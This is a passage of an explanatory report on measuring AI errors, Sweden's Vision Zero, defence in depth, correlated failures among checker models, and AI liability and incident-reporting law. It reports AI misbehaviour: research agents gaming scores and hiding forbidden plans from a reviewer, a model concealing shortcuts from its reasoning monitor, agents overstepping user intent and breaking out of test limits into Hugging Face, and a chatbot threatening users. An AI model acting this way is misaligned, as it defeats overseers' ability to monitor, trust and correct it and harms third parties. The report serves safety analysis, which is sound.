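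|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second rate is higher because one response can contain many claims. Both rates rose with GPT-5.1, then fell below their starting point with GPT-5.2, so a company's newer model is not always more accurate than its predecessor. OpenAI later reported a larger improvement in a faster kind of model. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3 per cent on difficult conversations that had been flagged for factual errors. OpenAI chose the questions and ran the tests itself.

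AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions from several fields. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so it does not reward blind guessing. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale that runs up to 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score had risen to 33 by the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and to 44 by the time of GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. If the questions stayed comparable, this is rapid progress within about a year.

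Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". As the newsletter karozieminski explains, this is how often a model that fails to give a correct answer gives a false one instead of declining to answer. The Decoder reported rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The figure for GPT-5.5 does not mean that it gets 86 per cent of all questions wrong.

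The published scores make it possible to work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.7 but has a higher hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't, it is more likely than Opus 4.7 to guess instead of declining. A hospital that chose between the two by hallucination rate would pick the model that is wrong more often. At one point MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

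Accuracy alone can mislead in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than any earlier model but also gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Opus 4.7. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the closest of these measures to an error rate, as long as readers also check how many questions the model declined. It is still a poor guide to ordinary use, because the questions are much harder than most that people ask a chatbot.

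### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

Most developers release a tested change along with many others, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) isolated the effect of working on particular failures. They asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures, including deception, hallucination, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

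For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model that anyone can download, and shared the results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the small model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

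They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. For example, if a model resisted 40 per cent of attempts to make it misbehave and training raised this to 70 per cent, the method closed half of the gap. The score for each failure combined three to five tests, and a method got no credit unless it improved on all of them.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, models trained with the agents' top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on a further test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. These checks matter because Chen and colleagues found that gains from optimising for a single test did not carry over to others.

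The failures became less common but did not disappear. In two of the runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing a method; they spent 6.4 hours on average. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers tackled. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods are each scored with some random error, the top score will be high purely by luck. Chen and colleagues accept that this biases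 the comparison and do not treat it as a direct contest.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent tried to exploit the same kind of luck by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Other agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods came near the top of its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Without the monitoring, a few of the reported improvements could have been measurement errors.

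The approach also depends on having a test for the failure. Chen and colleagues point out that there may be no test for a new or rare failure, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Their results are good evidence that people can reduce a failure once they can measure it, but provide little evidence about failures that nobody has noticed yet.

### When a failure becomes harder to see

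A score can also improve because a model has stopped revealing a failure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, usually with the help of other AI models, to catch bad behaviour. In October 2026 Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

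The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing, though it would have looked like a great success to anyone who counted only the open mentions. Google gave this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if the hospital in the earlier example punished pharmacists for reporting wrong doses, reports would fall whether or not fewer patients were harmed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

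Developers can guard against this by measuring the behaviour without relying on the model's account of it. They might check whether a program works, for instance, or plant a shortcut and record whether the model takes it. The training run does not show that every measured improvement is false. The driverless car figures, for example, would be hard to produce by concealment, because a company has little chance of hiding a serious crash on a public street.

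### Getting it right every time

A model that usually succeeds can still be unsuitable for a task where somebody has to rely on every answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between succeeding usually and succeeding every time, using 544 questions that people find easy. One is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple sums, reading words in a picture or following an arrow.

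The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with different details. Kelly and colleagues at Google gave each question to 18 models six times. They then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
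| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models, the best in the test, averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. All seven almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right, so they seldom lacked the skill entirely.

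Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each independent try would get 16 in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better than this because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again or taking a majority vote might help with the second kind of error, but not the first.

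Adding a second model does not always help, because different models can fail on the same question. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but seldom failed on the other three. Such shared failures make layered defences weaker than they look. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

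The results do not show that the models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each group, but did not ask the same people 16 times. Individual answers were right 91 per cent of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates should not be applied to everyday use. They counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by more than four percentage points.

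Reliability lags behind capability, but both are improving on these questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on all 16 tries in 50 per cent of the groups, compared with 74 per cent for Fable 5.2. The share of groups with at least one failure fell from 16.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The gap matters most for agents because each step of a task is another chance to fail, though they can correct some mistakes by checking their work. Kelly and colleagues tested only single answers, so their figures cannot be converted into a failure rate for agents.

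Agents can also fail by doing more than anyone asked. In the system card for its 2026 model GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that in tests on programming tasks the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not requested, though this remained rare. The system card also describes a large advance in the model's hacking ability. A more skilled agent can do more damage when it oversteps, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, so it must overstep less often just to keep the expected harm constant.

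### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Unlike tests, which measure errors under chosen conditions, incident databases record what went wrong in actual use. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor rely largely on public reports, such as news stories. Their totals can rise because AI is doing more harm per use, because more people are using it, because journalists have become more interested in it, or because the editors have widened their definition of an incident. Readers can't tell from a total alone which of these explanations is right.

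The number of crashes counted for driverless cars depends heavily on the definition used, even where companies must report crashes by law. Teoh and colleagues started with every crash report that operators of highly automated cars filed over three and a half years.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
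| Crashes that a person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

A newspaper could accurately have reported either 1,692 "incidents" or 159. Some reports concerned a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers, by contrast, fail to report about half of their crashes. In June 2025 the regulator raised the damage threshold above which companies must report a crash, which could lower the count sharply without making any car safer. New reporting duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, will tend to raise counts of AI incidents.

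Even a perfect count of errors or harms can't give a rate without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, questions answered or patients treated. Cruise, a rival of Waymo owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the second-to-last category and Waymo had 64, but these counts don't show which was safer. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't tell how often other companies' cars crash. Most AI products also lack public data on exposure.

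To calculate a rate, the people who run these databases would need developers to report how much their systems are used for each purpose, and a fixed rule for what everyone must report. Until then, changes in the total are poor evidence of whether AI is becoming more dangerous or safer.

The records are more useful for finding out how systems fail. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise car. According to Bloomberg, the car then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. A database counts this as one incident, the same as a scraped bumper, but the details revealed a dangerous response that engineers could correct. Cruise stopped running driverless cars that same month.

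## Designing systems so that errors do little damage

Since 1997 Sweden has based its road safety policy on the assumption that people will keep making mistakes in traffic. The policy, Vision Zero, aims to eventually eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the roads, but not all crashes. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) explain in *Vision Zero* that accidents "cannot be totally avoided", so engineers should keep crash forces below the level that does lasting damage to a human body. Claes Tingvall headed road safety at the Swedish road authority when it devised the policy.

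Vision Zero also changes who has to act after a crash. Under ordinary traffic law, somebody has nearly always broken a rule, and the courts deal with that person. In Sweden road users must still follow the rules, but if they don't know them, or can't or won't follow them, the designers of roads and vehicles must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

### Speed limits, barriers and roundabouts

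Tingvall and Haworth derive long-term speed limits from what people can survive in a well-designed car with their seat belts on.

| Collisions the road makes possible | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits another from the side | 50 km/h |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these | 100 km/h or more |

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it carries 2.8 times as much at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. A town that wants faster traffic must therefore keep pedestrians and cars apart. According to *Vision Zero* (Eveby and Håkansson, 2024), Sweden allows more than 80 km/h in the countryside only where a barrier separates the two directions, except on roads with little traffic. The exception suggests that Sweden still weighs safety against cost and travel time, although one of the rules proposed for its Vision Zero policy is that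 life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits.

Many of these barriers stand on "2+1" roads, which have two lanes in one direction and one in the other, with the extra lane switching sides at intervals. This layout fits on an ordinary road 13 metres wide. *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers*, from the Swedish road research institute VTI, records almost 100 deaths and 400 severe injuries a year in the 1990s on the roads due to be converted. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Median Barriers* reports that the first trial, in 1998, met considerable scepticism but worked extremely well against head-on collisions. The trial road had a history of fatal crashes, so some of the improvement might have been due to chance. But as the programme grew, the death rate on converted roads was about 80 per cent lower than before. Drivers often hit the barriers, usually without getting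 hurt.

Roundabouts similarly slow cars down, so the crashes that do happen are less severe than at traffic lights. Tingvall and Haworth point out that a safe intersection may have more accidents than a less safe one. A regulator who judged intersections by the number of crashes could therefore choose the one where more people die.

Other measures reduce the number of errors. An alcohol interlock stops a drunk driver from starting the car, whereas a seat belt only makes a crash less harmful. Lower speeds do both, because drivers have more time to react and hit things less hard. With the hospital's dosing software, a better model suggests fewer wrong doses, while a pump that cannot deliver a lethal amount makes a wrong dose less dangerous.

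### What Sweden has achieved

The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021) gives the long-run figures.

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 772 | 12.0 |
| 2000 | 591 | 8.5 |
| 2010 | 266 | 3.5 |
| 2020 | 204 | 2.6 |

Sweden's road death rate fell by 59 per cent between 2000 and 2010, about twice as fast as in the decade before. Part of that fall occurred because Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010. There were about 52 road suicides a year in 2017–2019, and if the number was similar in 2010, the change in counting accounts for about a sixth of the fall in deaths.

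It is harder to say how much of the rest is due to Vision Zero, because deaths had been falling since the 1960s and cars became safer in other countries too. In *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, Elvik and Nævestad examined Norway, which takes a similar approach. They thought it "highly likely" that this had improved safety there, but their statistical models could not establish cause. The evidence is stronger for particular measures, such as barriers, than for the policy as a whole.

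Progress has since slowed. Sweden missed its 2007 target, mainly because it had put too few effective measures in place, according to the Swedish Road Administration's own *Management by objectives*. It met its 2020 target of at most 220 deaths, but that was a pandemic year with less traffic, and deaths were back up to 229 in 2023. Even so, Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the European Union in 2024, with 20 deaths per million people against an average of 45, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring Road Safety Progress in the EU* (2026).

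The next target is at most 133 deaths in 2030. Transport Analysis (2025), a Swedish government agency, wrote that halving road deaths by then "appears realistic" if current trends continue. The Commission disagrees, and later figures support the Commission's view. The European Transport Safety Council's page *Sweden* gives 208 deaths for 2025. Deaths have fallen by about 1 per cent a year since 2019, and would now have to fall by almost 9 per cent a year to meet the target.

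Speeding is one reason for the shortfall. In 2020 only 49 per cent of traffic on state roads kept to the speed limit, about the same share as in 1996. Unlike steel cable barriers, speed limits only work if drivers obey them. Barriers between cars also do not help cyclists who fall off their bicycles. The Commission reports that serious injuries in crashes involving a single bicycle rose from 1,600 a year in 2017–2019 to 2,200 in 2023.

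### Four factors in expected harm

A simple formula shows how preventing errors and reducing their severity fit together:

expected harm = uses × error rate × share not caught × severity

Suppose a hospital group uses the dosing software a million times a year, the software suggests a wrong dose once in 1,000 uses, and pharmacists catch 90 per cent of the wrong doses. Then 100 patients a year still receive a wrong dose. Ninety of them spend two extra days each in hospital and the other ten spend 82 extra days each, which adds up to 1,000 extra days, or an average of ten per patient.

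The hospitals are considering three improvements. They could buy a model that makes half as many errors, or give pharmacists a better checking procedure that catches 95 per cent of errors. Or they could use a pump that stops after a set amount until a second nurse approves more, so that no overdose causes more than ten extra days in hospital.

| Measure | Wrong doses suggested | Wrong doses given | Average extra days | Total extra days |
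|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Half as many errors | 500 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Cap on damage | 1,000 | 100 | 2.8 | 280 |
| All three | 500 | 25 | 2.8 | 70 |

The cap reduces harm the most here because a tenth of the patients account for 82 per cent of it, even though as many patients as before receive a wrong dose. If every wrong dose caused ten extra days, the cap would achieve nothing, so a hospital has to know how harm is distributed among its patients before it can choose.

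The last row also holds only if the measures do not affect one another. Pharmacists who trust the new pump may check less carefully, and a more accurate model may leave only errors that are harder to spot. The second approval also delays treatment for patients who need more than the pump's limit.

Expected harm is an average, so it can hide a rare disaster, such as a shared fault that produces 10,000 wrong doses in one day. The pump would still limit the injury to each patient, but not the number of patients injured. To limit that number, there must be a cap on how many hospitals a single fault can affect.

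### Three safeguards and one shared cause

Most safety plans combine several safeguards, each meant to catch what the one before it missed. Engineers call this defence in depth, and often compare the safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because an accident happens only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and that Google DeepMind relies on it to prevent misuse.

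If three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of errors, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of errors get past all three. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once. This cause alone lets through 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, of errors. The remaining, independent misses add slightly less than 0.1 per cent, so about 0.6 per cent of errors get through in total. That is about six times as many as when the safeguards fail independently, and the shared cause accounts for about 85 per cent of them.

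| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Three safeguards with one shared cause of failure | 0.59% |
| The same three, with half as many independent misses | 0.51% |
| A fourth safeguard of the same kind | 0.51% |
| A fourth that misses half of all errors, but independently of the others | 0.29% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind can never bring the figure below 0.5 per cent, but adding a much worse safeguard with different weaknesses halves it. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research, arguing that a technique that fails more often can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

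### Why similar models miss the same errors

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, but the two are likely to share weaknesses because companies train them on similar text with similar methods. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture shared more errors.

Shared failures were a problem before language models. John Knight and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recently repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote using 23 models and three programming languages. Many failures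 were again shared. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that variety helped in two recent studies, but that failures were still far from independent in both.

Taking a vote among models does not reliably prevent errors, because models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which model that was.

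Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If p₁ is 10 per cent and p₂ is 5 per cent, both checkers would accept 0.5 per cent of false claims if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.26, they would both accept 2.2 per cent. If the first checker accepted every false claim that the second accepts, the figure would be 5 per cent, ten times as high as with independent errors, even though neither checker had become less accurate.

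Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether the model treats a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Accuracy matters as well as variety, so a hospital that replaces its second checker with a less accurate one from another company may gain nothing. Variety should help more when both checkers are accurate. In the example with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the same fall in correlation would cut shared errors by almost a quarter.

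Shared errors are hard to count because operators seldom know the right answers in advance. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. From these contradictions, an operator can tell that the models share at least 6 errors. The operator can't detect the other 4, because a model that accepts only the false claim is as consistent as one that accepts only the true claim. The check therefore reveals least about models trained to be consistent.

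Safeguards can also fail together for reasons outside the models. If a clerk enters a baby's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 8, two excellent models from different companies may both approve a dangerous dose. A pharmacist who relies on the same record may also approve it, but a nurse who sees the baby can catch the error.

### Limits on the damage an AI system can do

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied this thinking to AI development in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Drawing on Perrow, they argued that organisations should focus on "ensuring that accidents do not cascade into catastrophes" rather than solely on eliminating accidents. They recommended gradual release, loosely coupled components, human checks on irreversible decisions, plans for responding to incidents, and designs that fail in the least harmful way. They still wanted companies to show that a system was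 safe before training it. These were proposals, so OpenAI's account of its 2026 breach of Hugging Face is better evidence of how such measures work in practice.

*Staged release* means giving a new system to a few users first. Suppose a country's hospitals use the dosing software a million times a day, and a new version has a fault that affects one use in 100,000. If investigators need a week to trace the fault, a full release would produce about 70 wrong doses in that time. A release to 1 per cent of the hospitals would probably produce one or none.

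The benefit of a staged release depends on why faults take time to discover. If the hospitals always notice a fault at the tenth wrong dose and can switch the software off at once, they will have about ten wrong doses with or without staging, though staging will spread them over a longer period. Staging helps most when harm takes time to appear, when people are slow to respond, or when errors come all at once. It is unlikely to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one use in 10 million has only a 0.7 per cent chance of appearing during a week at 1 per cent of the hospitals.

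*Limits on what an agent may do* are the closest equivalent to a road barrier, because they work even if nobody knows why the agent made a mistake. A hospital could let an agent read records and draft orders but give it no password for the pumps, and could limit how many records it can change in an hour. OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face because the limits around their tests had gaps. A road barrier only has to withstand cars that hit it by accident, but those agents were looking for a way out. Operators should therefore treat such a limit as one more safeguard that may fail.

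Human approval makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money abroad or giving a drug. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and five are irreversible, a supervisor can think about those five. Someone who has to approve all 1,000 will soon approve them without reading. Hendrycks and colleagues recount a disclosure by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the unlock codes for its intercontinental missiles to "00000000", which made the locks almost useless.

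*Reversing changes* can limit the damage after an error has got through. Operators can keep old copies of files and earlier versions of a model, and hold deletions for a few days before they become final. This works only until somebody acts on the error. A hospital can restore a patient's record in seconds, but it cannot take back a dose that a nurse has already given based on the incorrect record. A backup also cannot undo the harm if an agent has published private data.

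*Monitoring after release* shortens the time during which a fault does damage, if someone responds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a model to write uplifting text. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. It was still in training, so the mistake was embarrassing rather than dangerous. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff received an alert but let the test continue. The company's new rule for the most severe alerts still gives staff half an hour to check whether the alarm is false, which is a long time for an agent that can take thousands of actions. Software that hospitals depend on is also harder to pause than a test, which is one reason hospitals need working manual procedures and governments need emergency plans.

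### Releasing early to learn from small failures

Some faults appear only in real use, and others, like calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, are far more common there than developers predicted. A developer can therefore argue for releasing a system early, while it is still weak and few people rely on it, so that engineers and regulators can learn from its failures how to make later systems safer. In terms of the formula, society would accept a higher error rate while the number of uses and the severity are low, in return for a lower rate when both are high.

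This argument works well for Sweden's barriers. Engineers put up the first one on a single stretch of road, deaths and injuries were easy to count, and other roads of the same type carried the same kind of traffic. Sweden then built more. For an early release to be useful, people must similarly be able to see the failure, the developer must act on it, and the next system must be enough like the last for the lesson to apply.

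Developers don't always act on what they learn. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and began writing hateful messages in less than a day. Seven years later the company released its Bing chatbot to a select group of users, and some soon received threats from it. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that Microsoft had put speed ahead of safety. The small release did limit how many people received the threats.

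Early release also brings the developer knowledge and revenue, while the harm falls largely on other people, such as a user hurt by following bad medical advice. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part after hearing about the risks, but the pedestrian trapped under the Cruise car in San Francisco had not consented. Early release might still cause less harm overall if there were no safer way to find a fault, but that excuse is much weaker for a developer that could have found the fault in a simulation.

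Developers may also learn little about large failures from small ones. Years of wrong answers from single chatbots did not prepare OpenAI for agents that worked together to break into another company. A system can also perform well and still have a serious weakness. The Go program KataGo played far better than any amateur, but researchers found a flaw that allowed amateurs to beat it consistently. Other harms emerge so slowly that a successful first year is weak evidence of safety. Asbestos and leaded petrol were widely used long before people understood the damage they did.

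Experience after release is therefore most useful for faults that are common, quick to appear and possible to repair. It helps much less with rare faults, and Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, from which humanity would never recover. To prevent a failure that allows no second attempt, developers have to rely on evidence gathered beforehand.

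## Laws, liability and public preparation for AI failures

Lawmakers rarely require products to be free of risk, because that would rule out cars, medicines and power stations. Legislators and courts instead decide how much *residual risk* to allow, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. They also decide who pays when somebody gets hurt.

### How much residual risk is acceptable

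The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from prohibited to largely unregulated (Teichmann, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*). Its main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing and many medical devices. *Article 9*, published by the European Commission, requires the developer of such a system to first remove or reduce each risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. The developer must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

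Under this order, the maker of the hospital's dosing software may not simply print a warning about tenfold overdoses if it could program in a maximum dose. But Article 9 gives no figure for acceptable risk, and the developer is the first to judge what is acceptable. The developer must test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, which at least stops it from picking a pass mark after seeing the results. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Legislators dropped that phrase, and legal scholars disagree about whether developers may now weigh safety against cost.

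British law is clearer about cost. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually call making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the test in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose an extra check on the dosing software would cost a hospital £200,000 a year and prevent harm worth £100,000. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the hospital would probably have to pay for it, because a cost of twice the benefit is seldom grossly disproportionate. If the check cost £5 million, the hospital could refuse.

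Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets outer limits. It normally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. These figures describe the risk to one person, so they are the same whether deaths are scattered or happen in a single disaster. Even with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of everybody in Britain dying together, each person's risk would be only one in a million. The regulator therefore has a separate guideline for large accidents, which has no equivalent in Article 9. It treats a yearly chance above one in 5,000 of killing 50 or more people at once as intolerable.

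Most developers do not yet have to comply with Article 9. The EU postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the delay was needed because technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the rules will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after the deadline. A hiring system sold to a private company in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

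### Products that cannot be made safe

American law has a doctrine for "unavoidably unsafe" products. It comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of accident law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 402A, published in 1965, makes sellers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every possible care. Comment k makes an exception for products that, given what people know at the time, are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the day, which could do serious damage but protected people from a disease that almost always kills.

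The seller of such a product is exempt from this strict form of liability if the benefits justify the risk, the seller made the product properly, and it comes with proper directions and warnings. The exception does not protect a negligent seller.

The claim that harm was unavoidable fails for the dosing software, because its maker could cap the dose or send unusual cases to a pharmacist. Some errors would remain, but that is irrelevant because a court asks whether a safer design would have prevented the harm that occurred. The claim is stronger for general chatbots, because no known training method removes all their false statements. Even so, models differ greatly in how often they guess, and an injured user's lawyer could point to a rival model that declines to answer the same question.

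AI companies also have difficulty giving useful warnings. A vaccine leaflet lists particular reactions and how common they are, so a doctor knows what to look for, but a user warned that a chatbot "can make mistakes" still doesn't know which answer to doubt. The rabies patient also chose the vaccine, usually with a doctor's advice, whereas the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car never agreed to use the product. Most courts apply comment k only to medicines and medical devices, and many require the manufacturer to justify it for each product, so it would probably protect few AI companies.

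Whether a harm is legally unavoidable can depend on whether the court takes the product's design as given. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 2011, the parents of a girl who had seizures after a vaccination argued that the manufacturer should have used a safer design. A 1986 federal law protected manufacturers from claims over "unavoidable" side effects. The majority took the vaccine's design as given, so it considered a side effect unavoidable if good manufacturing and warnings could not prevent it. The two dissenting justices thought the manufacturer should also have to show that no safer design was feasible. AI companies would prefer the majority's reading, because nearly all of a model's errors are unavoidable if a court takes the model as given.

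But the same law set up a fund that pays people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Its money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents, and it has paid out more than $5 billion. AI companies that ask for similar protection have no comparable fund.

American courts have only begun to decide whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

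### When developers must report an incident

Other companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents, though some of these requirements had not taken effect by December 2026. The table covers the EU, California and New York.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
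| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
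| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

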